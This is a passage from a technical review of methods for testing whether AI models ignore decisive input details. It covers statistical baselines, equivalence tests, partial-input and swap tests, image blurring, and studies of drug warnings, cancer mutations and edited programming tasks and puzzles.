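Giving both versions the same random seed, the number that starts the sampling, also reduces noise, but the baseline must then treat seeds the same way. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, changed patients' stated race and sex in pain cases. With the same seed, Google's Gemma 3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 5.7% of pairs. Repeating an identical prompt with a new seed changed the decision 17.9% of the time, so comparing these two figures might make the model seem more stable when the patient changed. With different seeds in both comparisons, the decision changed 19.3% of the time when the patient changed and 17.9% when the prompt was identical.

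Repeated runs can't replace benign edits, because they don't change the wording. In the MedPerturb data, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model exceeded the noise between runs, but only 2 of those 14 also exceeded the paraphrase baseline. The two tests used different statistics, which may explain part of that drop.

### Tests of direction

When the tester knows the required answer, the direction in which an answer changes is more informative than whether it changes. Suppose 100 edits should each turn "reduce the dose" into "full dose", and 60 answers change, 50 in the required direction and 10 in the opposite one. The share of full-dose answers rises by 40 percentage points, while a perfect model's would rise by 100. The 40-point rise is lower than the 53% from the flip-rate correction because changes in the wrong direction count against the model.

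McNemar's test, which Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend, uses only the pairs whose answers differ. If the edit has no effect, each of these pairs is equally likely to change in either direction, so the test compares the split of 50 to 10 with an expected 30 to 30. It needs only one run per version. It can miss opposite effects that cancel out, as in the earlier example of "not" in restaurant reviews.

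Yang and colleagues used regression to measure the direction of an effect on a continuous scale. They had Qwen3-32B classify 4,472 short biographies as belonging to a professor or a nurse. Changing a biography's gender to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" (how strongly the model favours that answer) by about 0.5. The flip rate was only 0.7 percentage points above the paraphrase baseline, because the log-odds typically varied by 15 to 20 between biographies, so a shift of 0.5 seldom changed the answer.

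A response can have a clear direction and still be too small. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which tested language models as stand-ins for survey respondents, points out that a common standardised effect size divides the average shift by how much the shifts vary. A model that moves every answer by nearly the same tiny amount therefore gets a large effect size. An omission test has to compare the shift with the required change.

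### Showing that a response is missing

A test may find no significant response only because its sample is too small. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran a pilot with four patient cases. Even if all four decisions had changed in the same direction, the p-value would have been 0.125, so no result could have been significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. Conversely, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) notes that with more than 11,000 paired trials, an effect far too small to matter will still be statistically significant.

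An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. The tester chooses a margin m, the largest effect that would still count as negligible, and tries to show that the true effect lies between −m and +m. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, one against each limit. At the 5% level this amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval fits inside the margin. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, gives the number of pairs needed for an 80% chance of success when the true effect is zero:

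n = d × [(1.645 + 0.842) / m]²

Here d is the share of pairs in which the two outcomes differ. Singh wanted to know whether two compressed versions of a model were equally accurate to within 2 percentage points. The two versions differed on 17.66% of questions, so the comparison needed 2,730 questions, but the evaluation had used 1,000.

Omission tests on yes-or-no decisions can need far fewer pairs because the factor should change the answers so much. If the share of full-dose answers should rise by 100 points, showing that it moved by less than 10 is strong evidence that the model largely ignored the factor. When answers differ in 15% of pairs, this takes 93 pairs, while showing that the share moved by less than 5 points takes 371.

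The margin has to come from the task and be fixed beforehand. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calculates its margins from its own data and uses them only to state which effects the data rule out. Such margins are still useful to a reader who can judge whether an effect smaller than the margin would matter.

If a model responds in none of 60 independent pairs, the 95% upper bound on its true response rate r is about 5%, because the chance of seeing no response, (1 − r)⁶⁰, falls to 5% when r is 4.9%. For other sample sizes n, 3/n is a good approximation of the bound. The bound suits models with little noise, since a model with a benign flip rate of 15% would change about nine answers in 60 pairs even if it ignored the factor.

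The pairs must also be independent. In one part of Young and Matthews's study, each comparison had 60 pairs, but these came from only six patient cases. When the researchers treated the case as the unit of analysis, they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid recommendations.

### Positive controls

Even a tight bound near zero is uninformative if the test couldn't have registered a response. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included each patient's own pain rating in the prompt and asked each model for its assessment. Two of the four models copied the rating every time, so changing the patient's race or sex could not affect their answers. The researchers removed the rating before the main experiments.

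A related problem remained in the larger study, which covered 50 further cases. Nine of the 17 model configurations tested on them offered an opioid in at least 95% of responses about the white male reference patient, which left little room for the rate to be higher for other patients. The pain ratings were more informative because they did change with medical content: differences in the clinical case explained between 79% and 99% of their variation. In 237 of 238 comparisons by race and sex, the ratings were equivalent to within a quarter of a point on the ten-point scale.

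Yang and colleagues used the gender edit itself as a positive control by swapping the gender words and asking "Is this patient male?". The two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases, far above the paraphrase baseline. This showed that the models could distinguish the gender words and that the method could detect a strong response to them. As a negative control, they kept the question but raised the patient's age by one year, which produced almost no change beyond the baseline.

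Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, combined an equivalence test with a positive control to show that something was being ignored. Professional translators scored English-to-Korean translations, seeing each document whole so that they could judge its consistency. The researchers had made some of the documents by mixing passages from several translation systems. Coherent documents averaged 86.1 on a 100-point scale and mixed ones 86.9, which was equivalent within the 3-point margin the researchers had set in advance. Fourteen automatic scoring methods also showed no meaningful loss for the mixed documents.

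To check whether the mixing was too subtle to notice, Kim and colleagues showed three raters matched passages and asked which one read like the work of a single translator. The raters picked the coherent passage in 87.3% of trials, so people could perceive the inconsistency, but the scoring procedure didn't record it. This control tells us more about the human scores than the automatic ones, because it doesn't show that the scoring programs could detect the mixing.

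A positive control that asks a different question can't rule out redundancy in the original one.

### How many queries an audit needs

*XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies how many queries an auditor needs to find out whether a hidden model uses a feature at all. It calls a counterfactual pair *responsive* if the model gives different outputs for the two inputs. If a share ε of all pairs is responsive, the probability that n random pairs include no responsive pair is (1 − ε)ⁿ. To keep that probability below δ, the auditor needs about (1/ε) ln(1/δ) pairs. With δ at 5%, the auditor needs about 60 pairs if 5% of pairs are responsive, 300 if 1% are, and 3,000 if 0.1% are.

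Knowing the type of model can reduce the number of queries needed. A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and picks a class by whether the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose its owner answers each query with the nearest input that would receive the other class. That input differs from the original in each feature in proportion to the feature's weight, so any feature that stays the same has a weight of zero, and one query is enough to identify every feature the classifier ignores. For a decision tree whose owner reveals the path behind each answer, the number of queries needed in the worst case grows with the number of nodes in the tree.

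These results assume truthful explanations and a model that always gives the same output for the same input. A noisy language model violates the second assumption. With a benign flip rate of 15%, the auditor can expect a changed answer after about seven pairs even if the model ignores the feature. Before counting a pair as responsive, the auditor therefore needs to check it with repeated runs and benign edits.

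A responsive pair also shows only that the model uses the feature in at least one case. A model that uses kidney function for one patient in a hundred would pass an audit that requires only one responsive pair, yet it would ignore kidney function for almost every patient whose dose depends on it. To find that omission, the tester has to estimate how often the model responds to pairs where its answer should change.

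## Removing or swapping part of the input

A simple way to test whether a model needs part of its input is to remove that part. Researchers in language processing first did this to whole datasets, training new classifiers on only half of each example.

### Classifiers trained on half the input

A natural language inference (NLI) model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). The hypothesis alone shouldn't be enough to decide. But in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained classifiers on only the hypotheses from ten datasets, and on six of them the classifiers did better than always choosing the most common label. On SNLI, a collection of about 550,000 sentence pairs, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 69%, against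 34% for the most common label.

The way people made SNLI probably explains much of this. Crowd workers saw a photo caption and wrote one new sentence for each of the three labels. They often used words like "sleeping", "no" and "cat" in sentences meant to contradict the caption, so a classifier could guess the label without reading the caption.

A model trained on both sentences may learn the workers' habits, the real relation between the sentences, or some of each. The hypothesis-only classifier had to learn the habits because it was given no premise, so we can't infer from its accuracy that models trained on both sentences also ignore the premise. For example, the language model RoBERTa scored 91% on SNLI when trained on both sentences and 70% when trained on hypotheses alone. The extra 21 points must come from the premise, but the other 70 could come from either sentence.

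Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested the two-sentence model directly in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. They picked examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had answered correctly, kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise so that the label changed. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise, she is walking the ox in a green field, which contradicts the hypothesis. In the new premise, the ox is carrying her through the Sahara, which entails it.

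RoBERTa labelled about 73% of 300 such SNLI pairs correctly, and about 75% of another 300 from a related task. The word-counting model scored 16% and 24%. RoBERTa clearly used the premise in most cases, but it got only 42% right when the label should have changed from neutral to entailment, so the "they don't" in the title is too strong. In some of those errors, RoBERTa may have changed its answer to the wrong label, so they may not all be omission failures.

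Researchers still train partial-input models. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses one in a method for weakening such shortcuts. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) repeats the warning that a partial-input model's success shows that a cue exists, but not that other models use it.

A failed partial-input model doesn't prove that a dataset is free of shortcuts either. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built a dataset with a shortcut that no such model could find. They put one code word in each premise and one in each hypothesis, and the combination gave away the label:

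| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Premise has A** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **Premise has C** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
| **Premise has E** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Each code word occurs equally often with all three labels, so neither word alone helps predict the label, but a model given both can score 100% without understanding either sentence. Each word therefore has a first-order effect of zero but a large total effect. Real data contain weaker versions of this pattern. A hypothesis-only model scored 70.1% on SNLI, and adding the last noun of the premise raised its score to 74.6%, although that noun looks useless to a human reader.

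### Deleting words until few remain

In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) shortened the inputs to a trained model using a method they called input reduction. It estimates how much the model's confidence depends on each word, deletes the least important word, and repeats this for as long as the prediction stays the same. To find even shorter inputs, they also considered other unimportant words as candidates for deletion at each step.

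Researchers shortened the questions in a reading test and in a test about pictures, and the hypotheses in SNLI, to an average of between 1.5 and 2.3 words. In one example, a reading model had to say where the Broncos, an American football team, practised for the Super Bowl. The passage said that the Broncos practised at Stanford University and a rival team, the Panthers, at San Jose State. The researchers removed "Broncos" first because the model treated it as the least important word in the question. The model still answered "Stanford University", with slightly higher confidence, and kept that answer when only "did practice Super" was left.

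Shortening the inputs lowered people's accuracy from 76% to 41% in the picture test and from 76% to 28% on entailment examples from SNLI. The model had answered all of the sampled examples correctly and, by design, gave the same answers after the shortening.

These results are good evidence that the models were overconfident, but weaker evidence of omission. Without "Broncos", the question has no single right answer, but the reading model still had to pick a phrase from the passage. Keeping its first choice is not clearly an error, although its confidence should have dropped. Replacing "Broncos" with "Panthers" would be a better test, since the right answer would then be San Jose State. The search also looks only for deletions that leave the prediction unchanged, so the results are weak evidence of how often an ordinary deletion would do so.

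Feng and colleagues also trained the models to be uncertain about shortened inputs. Accuracy on normal inputs barely changed, and the reading model needed about five words of the question to keep its answer, up from 2.3.

### Why the filler matters

Training data rarely includes inputs with parts removed. Many image models can't accept a missing region, so the tester has to fill it with something, such as black pixels, and the model may react to the filler. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) named this problem missingness bias in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*.

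Researchers gradually covered 10,000 photographs with small black squares. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, began to answer "crossword puzzle", "maze" or "carton". When a quarter of the picture was black, most of its answers were unrelated to what was still visible. Many answers changed even when the researchers covered the least relevant areas first.

The filler also affected explanations of the model's answers. LIME, a popular explanation method, switches off random parts of a picture and scores each part by its effect on the output. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight filler colours. For ResNet-50, the parts LIME ranked highest with one colour matched those it ranked highest with another only slightly better than random choices would. When they covered the top-ranked parts, the model's answer changed about as quickly as when they covered parts chosen at random.

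Text has the same problem. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compares five ways of removing words, including cutting them out, replacing them with a special mask token and replacing their internal representations with zeros. Each method removed the same words. When BERT, an early language model, classified film reviews, its accuracy was up to 10 percentage points lower with zeros than with mask tokens.

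Hase and colleagues accept that a change in output after words are removed is a fact about the model, but argue that it isn't what people want to know. If a filler never appeared in training, the model's response to it depends partly on the model's random starting weights, not on what it learned about the task.

In omission tests, the bias can hide a failure. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a model correctly labels "tumor" but relabels "healthy" when they black out irrelevant areas and leave the tumour visible. Now suppose a model ignores the tumour completely but calls any partly blackened scan "healthy". When a tester blacks out the tumour, the answer changes from "tumor" to "healthy", as it should, so the model appears to pass. Blacking out an equally large area elsewhere, as a benign edit, would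 expose the problem. The bias can also cause a false alarm if the filler pushes a model back towards its original answer.

Sridhar and colleagues measure the bias by comparing how often the model predicts each class with and without random removals:

Missingness bias = KL(class shares on inputs with parts removed ‖ class shares on intact inputs)

If a model labels 50% of intact scans as healthy but 80% of scans with parts missing as healthy, the bias is 0.28 using base-2 logarithms. Predictions that switch in opposite directions cancel out in this measure.

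Testers can reduce this bias in several ways. Vision transformers, a type of image model, process a picture as a set of patches, so a tester can leave patches out without using any filler. Jain and colleagues found that this largely removed the bias. Hase and colleagues retrained BERT on damaged inputs, which raised its accuracy on inputs with missing words by up to 22.9 points and nearly erased the differences between fillers. But a retrained model is no longer the one the tester wanted to examine, which is also a problem with hypothesis-only classifiers. Sridhar and colleagues leave the model unchanged and apply a simple linear correction to its output scores.

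Retraining and output correction pose another risk for omission tests, which these papers don't address because they are about explanations. Both methods use the answer for the intact input as the target for the damaged one. Hase and colleagues, for instance, removed between 50% and 95% of the words in a training example and kept its label. This trains the model to keep the same answer when evidence is missing. If a tester then removes the one piece of evidence that decided the case, the answer may stay the same because of the retraining or correction.

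### The Counterfactual Attentiveness Test

Swapping avoids fillers, because each part of the new input is a normal piece of text or a normal picture. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, built a test on this idea for tasks whose inputs have two parts. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on an intact example, such as a premise and a hypothesis.
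2. Keep the example only if the model's prediction is not the default label, the one for parts that have nothing to do with each other. In three-label NLI the default is "neutral", and in reading tests it is "no answer".
3. Replace one part with the same part of another example, drawn at random.
4. Check whether the prediction changes. Repeat this with five random replacements per example and report the share of changed predictions, called attentiveness.

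The hypothesis "The other men were shuffled around" follows from the premise "The other men shuffled". Replacing the premise with "The dog barked" changes the correct label to neutral, so a model that still answers "entailment" has failed. A model that answered "neutral" for the original premise should give the same answer after the swap, so an unchanged answer alone doesn't show a failure.

The test assumes that two randomly paired parts are unrelated. Elazar and colleagues checked this by hand on 50 swapped inputs from each of ten datasets. The prediction should have changed in 92% to 100% of them. They dropped SNLI, where the default label was right for only 70% of the swapped pairs. Its premises are photo captions, many about "a man" or "a woman", and readers take both sentences to describe the same person. A sentence about a man pointing at a chalkboard therefore contradicts one about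 a person hiking with a big bag.

The lowest figure, 92%, is for a dataset of questions about pictures, where all the errors came from picture swaps. When the researchers swapped the question, the right answer changed in all 25 cases they checked. When they swapped the picture, it stayed the same in 4 of 25, mostly because the answer to a yes-or-no question was "no" for both pictures. A perfect model would therefore score only about 84% on picture swaps. The two models tested scored about 89% on question swaps but 64% and 65% on picture swaps, so their shortfall on picture swaps is about 20 points rather than 35.

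Among text datasets, the results depended mostly on the data. Every fine-tuned model scored at least 97% on RTE, a small NLI dataset, but scores ranged from 47% to 82% on MNLI, a much larger one. Elazar and colleagues also trained partial-input models on each dataset to check how well the performance of these models predicts attentiveness. Full models were mostly attentive on datasets where partial-input models did little better than always guessing the most common label. Results varied on datasets where partial-input models did well. Models were inattentive on MNLI, which has strong shortcuts, but scored above 95% on the reading datasets, which have even stronger ones.

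The most surprising result came from giving a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 solved examples in its prompt, in sets containing one example for each label. On MNLI, attentiveness fell from 92.9% with no examples to 66.0% with one set and 62.0% with three. Accuracy on the ordinary test questions rose, so a tester who looked only at accuracy would have concluded that the examples helped.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that GPT-3 may have memorised parts of the benchmark, which would help on the original pairs but not on newly mixed ones. Alternatively, GPT-3 may have used the new premise but applied the labels differently. The two sentences in each "neutral" solved example were about the same subject, so the prompt didn't show how to label unrelated sentences. If GPT-3 labelled them as contradictory, every swapped pair that began as a contradiction would count as inattention. Separate results for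 pairs that began as entailments would help to decide between these explanations.

A high score is also limited evidence. A model that only checks whether the two sentences share words would score well, because randomly paired sentences share few. A model that detects an unrelated premise may still miss a single changed word.

Elazar and colleagues tried to fix the problem by adding swapped pairs, labelled "neutral", to the MNLI training data of T5-large, a medium-sized language model. Its attentiveness rose from 71.5% to 99.7%, and its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. Unlike the repairs for missingness bias, this training teaches the model to abandon its answer when the evidence is gone. But the test uses the same kind of swap as the training, so T5 may only have learned to recognise unrelated sentences. Dong and Qin's networks, described earlier, were almost perfect on one kind of edit but much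 worse on another.

When the researchers put the swapped pairs in GPT-3's prompt, attentiveness rose from 66.2% to 76.7%, but accuracy fell from 77.4% to 66.4%. Adding ordinary neutral examples instead gave 69.3% attentiveness and 78.1% accuracy, so the larger share of neutral labels doesn't explain most of either change.

### The Visual Insensitivity Gap

The largest claim about missing sensitivity from these tests concerns vision-language models. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (Zhang, September 2026) reports that blurring the part of a picture a question asks about often leaves a model's output nearly unchanged.

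For each question, a program finds the main noun phrase, such as "spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?". An object detector draws a box around the best match in the picture, and another program traces its outline. Zhang blurs that region and calculates a Visual Sensitivity Index (VSI):

VSI = KL(f(· | x, q) ‖ f(· | x_σ, q))

Here x is the picture, x_σ is the picture with the region blurred at strength σ, q is the question, and f gives the model's probabilities for the next token. Zhang counts a case as insensitive if the index is below 0.05.

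The study covered six models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, from the LLaVA, Qwen and Idefics families, and three benchmarks. POPE's questions are about whether an object is present, MMVP's are about visual details that models tend to miss, and HallusionBench includes charts and illusions. Between 40% and 97% of cases were insensitive, depending on the model and benchmark. As a check, Zhang blurred the whole picture in 200 cases for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B. Only 6% were insensitive, compared with 41.5% when Zhang blurred just the region that the question was about. So the model depended on the picture, but often not on that region.

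To find out where the information was lost, Zhang tested each model's vision encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers for the language model. Using the encoder's output on 83 of the insensitive cases, Zhang trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell blurred pictures from clean ones. The probe was right 72% to 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of the same cases. Zhang concludes that the encoder's output contains information about the change, but the language model fails to use it.

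The models also tended to be insensitive on the same cases. When Zhang ranked the cases by VSI for each model, the average correlation between rankings was 0.40, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. It was highest on POPE (0.55) and lower on MMVP (0.34) and HallusionBench (0.32). The average was still 0.37 between models from different families, so Zhang describes insensitivity as a property of the cases and of how such models are usually trained.

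### Does an unmoved answer mean ignored evidence?

The measurements look reliable. The cases ranked similarly at different blur strengths, and covering the region instead of blurring it gave almost the same share of insensitive cases for Qwen3-VL-8B (42%). But Zhang never establishes that the blur changes the right answer, so it is unclear whether the models ignored evidence they should have used.

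POPE shows the difficulty, because half of its questions are about objects that aren't in the picture. The detector still found a region in more than 97% of the POPE and MMVP cases, so for absent objects it must usually have marked something else. If there is no spoon and Zhang blurs a fork, the right answer is still "no". Even when there is a spoon, it may be recognisable after blurring. Jain and colleagues point out that blurring leaks information, since they could still roughly tell what was in photographs they had blurred completely. Covering the region stops this leak, but a bowl of soup beside the spoon may still be enough to justify "yes", which is a case of redundancy.

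Many of the unmoved answers were correct. For Qwen3-VL-8B on POPE, the fifth of cases with the lowest VSI had an error rate of 10.5%. The most sensitive fifth had no errors, which fits Zhang's interpretation. But on MMVP the relationship was reversed, with error rates of 15% in the least sensitive fifth and 25% in the most sensitive. Averaged over the six models, the least sensitive fifth had about 1.7 times as many errors as the most sensitive on POPE, and about the same number on MMVP.

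The cut-off is also fairly high. With natural logarithms, which machine-learning software usually uses, an index of 0.05 corresponds roughly to a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85. A fall from 0.52 to 0.37, which reverses a yes-or-no answer, scores only 0.046, so it would count as insensitive.

The probe supports a weaker conclusion than the one Zhang draws. A probe can tell a blurred picture from a clean one by any trace of the blur, such as missing fine texture, even if the encoder doesn't represent whether there is a spoon. A more relevant probe would predict the answer to the question from the encoder's output. Zhang also subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy and reports a gap of 66 to 71 percentage points. But a probe that guessed at random would score 50% and still leave a gap of 39 to 48 points. The low rate of changed answers is also partly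 a result of selection, because Zhang chose the 83 cases for having a low VSI on one of the six models.

Agreement between models isn't conclusive either. If a blur misses the object or leaves enough evidence elsewhere, every competent model should keep its answer, so their rankings will agree.

Some of Zhang's cases are more convincing. In 11 of them, three models gave the same kind of confident wrong answer and the blur barely changed it. The examples shown include models denying objects that are plainly visible. Here the mistake itself already shows that the models failed to use the picture correctly. The index was also good at finding errors in some settings. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B on science questions with pictures, a randomly chosen wrong answer had a lower index than a randomly chosen right one 87% of the time. This result comes from only 46 questions and a blur of the whole picture. For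 LLaVA-1.5-7B on mathematics questions, the figure was 29%, so the wrong answers were usually more sensitive to the blur. Across the main benchmarks, the model's ordinary confidence was the best warning of an error, among single and combined measures, in 10 of 18 combinations of model and benchmark.

A tester could turn the method into an omission test by changing what the picture shows. If an image editor replaces the only spoon with bare tablecloth, a model that still answers "yes" to "Is there a spoon in the image?" is wrong.

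## Small edits that change the correct answer

Testers can change the correct answer by editing pictures or text, such as a lab value, a word in a task or a sentence that reports a result.

Many language researchers adopted this idea around 2020. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (2020), Gardner and colleagues asked dataset builders to make small edits to their own test examples, usually ones that change the correct label. An example and its edited versions form a *contrast set*, and a model passes only if it labels all of them correctly. In the same year, Ribeiro and colleagues published CheckList, which includes *directional tests* for cases where the tester knows only which way the output should move. For example, adding "You are lame" to a message about an airline should not make a classifier rate the message as more positive.

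### Why both answers must be right

Testers usually start from a rule or fact that determines the correct answer, and keep the question and answer options the same where possible. They give the model each case separately, so it can't find the important detail by comparing them.

A deterministic model that ignores the edited detail gets at most one question in each pair right. It could therefore score 50% on individual questions and 0% on pairs. Guessing at random among five options scores 20% on individual questions and 4% on pairs.

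If a model gets a share *a* of the original cases right and a share *b* of the edited ones, its pair accuracy is at least *a* + *b* − 1 and at most the smaller of *a* and *b*. If both shares are 80%, pair accuracy is between 60% and 80%.

Low pair accuracy can have causes other than omission. A model that never learned the rule will also fail, and so will one that changes its answers at random, which can be detected by checking whether benign edits change its answers too. Repeating an answer that was right for the original case, as GPT-5 often did with diagnoses, is stronger evidence of omission.

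### Adding and withdrawing a drug warning

Hou and colleagues turned prescribing recommendations into structured records of the drug, the patients covered, the recommended action and any exceptions. A program wrote 467 questions from these records. Of these, 284 describe a fixed patient and 183 change a detail such as age, pregnancy, kidney function or another illness. The researchers linked cases into 89 pairs. Models wrote a brief rationale, then chose one or more options, and an answer counted as correct only if it matched the correct set exactly.

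On average, the 28 models answered both cases correctly in only 20.0% of pairs. The table shows this score for some of the models, along with their accuracy when the patient's details triggered a warning and when the details removed it.

| Model | Warning applies | Warning no longer applies | Both cases in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
| GPT-5 | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
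| GPT-5.2 | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| **Mean of 28 models** | **57.7%** | **37.1%** | **20.0%** |

Twenty-five of the 28 models did worse when they had to withdraw a warning. The exceptions were Gemini-3.1-Pro and two small medical models that did poorly on both kinds of case. Newer models were not always better, since GPT-5.2 scored below GPT-5 in all three columns.

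Medical training raised scores but did not narrow the gap between cases that add a warning and cases that withdraw one. MedGemma-27B, a medical version of Gemma-3-27B, scored about 22 points higher than the general model on both, so the gap stayed at about 43 points.

Average accuracy on the changed cases varied widely with the type of patient information: 84.5% for pregnancy, 51.5% for kidney or dose thresholds, and 30.0% for rules that depended on another medical condition. Hou and colleagues suggest that models do well when a detail points directly to a familiar danger, as pregnancy often does. Models have more trouble when a detail limits a warning they already associate with the drug. The medical models, for instance, often applied a threshold too broadly, missed an exception or recommended stronger action than the rule required.

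The written rationales support this account. When the model wrongly kept a warning, it mentioned the change in 85.6% of answers and kept the same drug in 69.8%, so in at least 55% it mentioned the change but didn't act on it. Those answers make up more than a third of all answers to questions where the warning no longer applied.

A tendency to avoid answering "None of the above" might also explain part of the gap, because that is often the right answer when a warning no longer applies. In the case of the man with back pain, the question is which painkiller "requires dose reduction", and that wording suggests that one of them does. A model with this tendency would do worse on these cases even if it handled warnings perfectly. Adding questions where "None of the above" is right for an unrelated reason would show how much this tendency contributes to the gap.

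### Mutations that stop a drug from working

A tumour with the T315I mutation in the gene ABL1 won't respond to the cancer drug imatinib. In *From Mutation to Medication*, Ashrafi and Daneshjou (2026) tested whether language models take account of facts like this. Each prompt described a 62-year-old patient with metastatic cancer, named a mutation and a proposed drug, and asked whether the drug was suitable for that mutation.

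The main dataset came from CIViC, a database that experts maintain. CIViC lists the mutation as causing resistance to the drug in 312 cases and as making the tumour sensitive to it in 418. The researchers compared resistant and sensitive cases that involved the same gene and equally strong evidence. The drug and type of cancer could still differ, so this is a weaker comparison than a counterfactual pair, in which one case is an edited version of the other.

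Even so, it prevented a serious misreading. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, endorsed the drug in 81.4% of resistant cases, either strongly recommending it or saying to consider it. But it also endorsed the drug in 82.3% of sensitive cases, so it was apparently agreeing with almost any proposal. Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models in this section's studies, endorsed the drug in 23.7% of resistant cases and 70.1% of sensitive ones. After matching, its gap was 39.7 percentage points, the largest of the ten models. GPT-5 was next at 38.9 points, and the older GPT-4o had a gap of 16.7.

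Ashrafi and Daneshjou did not confirm their original hypothesis. Their preregistered test compared mutations within the same gene-drug pair and counted only strong recommendations. In the 14 genes they set aside for confirmation, the effect went in the predicted direction for eight of nine models but was statistically significant for only three. They call the result "null-to-weak" and say the test had too little statistical power. They treat the matched gap as exploratory because they chose it after seeing this result.

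The choice of database also had a large effect on the apparent failure rate. A second database, OncoKB, covers 175 of the 312 resistant cases and confirms resistance in only 41. On those 41, GPT-4.1 endorsed the drug once, or 2.4% of the time, compared with 35.3% on the full set. Three other models, including Claude Opus 5, also endorsed it at most once. Some of the failures on the full set may therefore reflect disagreement about the right answer. But mutations on which both databases agree are probably also better known, and so easier for the models.

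The researchers also tested whether models fail to use knowledge they already have. When asked directly whether a mutation caused resistance, seven models answered yes in 63.5% to 88.5% of the resistant cases. GPT-4o still endorsed the drug in 60.5% of the cases where it had answered yes. Quoting its own conclusion in the prompt lowered this to 0.9%, so GPT-4o seems to have made the error only because the conclusion was not in the prompt.

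However, when the prompt falsely told GPT-4o that it had concluded the opposite, it endorsed the drug in 95.2% of the same cases. The reminder had apparently worked because GPT-4o followed whatever conclusion the prompt attributed to it. The false statement had much less effect on Claude Opus 5, whose endorsements rose from 9.9% to 17.6%, a change that was not statistically significant.

### Familiar problems with a new answer

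A model may have seen a well-known problem and its solution many times in training. If a small edit changes the correct answer, the model can still give the memorised solution and ignore the new wording.

In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) tested this with 50 programming exercises from the practice website LeetCode. Claude Sonnet 4 edited each exercise by replacing one word at a time, for example "max" with "min", for up to ten steps. Six models then wrote programs for the edited exercises, and the researchers ran them on the tests for the *original* exercises. A program that passed counted as a failure to adapt to the edits.

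With the original function names in place, 46% of the programs still passed, so the researchers report that 54% reacted to the edit. This measure is rough because broken programs also fail the tests. Models failed about 8% to 15% of the unedited exercises, and using those rates as *b* in the earlier correction for random flips gives an estimate that 46% to 50% really reacted. Ismailov and Asanova acknowledge that some edited exercises may still have been compatible with the original tests, so the measure may also miss programs that followed the edit and still passed.

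The function names provide better evidence of memorised solutions. A descriptive name can be enough to identify the exercise. When the researchers gradually deleted the exercise text but kept the name, about 85% of programs passed the original tests. Replacing the name with a neutral word lowered this to 65%. It also lowered the pass rate after word swaps from 46% to 34%, which suggests that the name had led some models to write the old solution. In a word-swap test, a name such as "findMax" repeats the original instruction, so leaving it in place gives the model two conflicting instructions.

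In *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) wrote 149 variations of 25 well-known logic puzzles by hand, changing details so that the usual answer was wrong. In one puzzle, a man must measure out four litres using jugs. In the edited version, one jug already contains four litres, so the correct number of pours is zero.

OpenAI's o3 did best, solving 59.7% of the variations, followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro with 58.4% and Claude Sonnet 4 with 54.4%. GPT-4o solved 29.5%. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues describe the models' accuracy on the original puzzles as near perfect. Many of the variations are easier than the originals, so greater difficulty probably doesn't explain most of the drop.

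Some errors closely resemble the medication failures. In a familiar riddle, a condemned man can safely enter a room of lions that haven't eaten for three years, because they must be dead. The edited version changes three years to three days. One model repeated the new number and still argued that the lions would probably be dead.

Other variations are less convincing. In a puzzle about three ants on a triangle, each ant normally chooses a direction at random, and the chance of a collision is 3/4. The edited version says that all the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction", which should make a collision impossible. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all answered 3/4. But one explained that it had interpreted the phrase as "randomly pick a direction", so it had noticed the odd wording and treated it as a slip, as a person might. The accuracy figures also count every wrong answer,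 not just the memorised one, so they aren't rates of omission failure.

The two studies had different results on whether extra reasoning helps. In the puzzle study, o3, a reasoning model, solved 48 variations that GPT-4o missed and missed three that GPT-4o solved. The gap is large, though the models also differ in other ways. Prompting five smaller models to read each puzzle twice and avoid memorised solutions also raised their accuracy by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points. In the programming study, however, the reasoning versions adapted to the word swaps no better than the ordinary versions.

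### Changing the numbers or the rules

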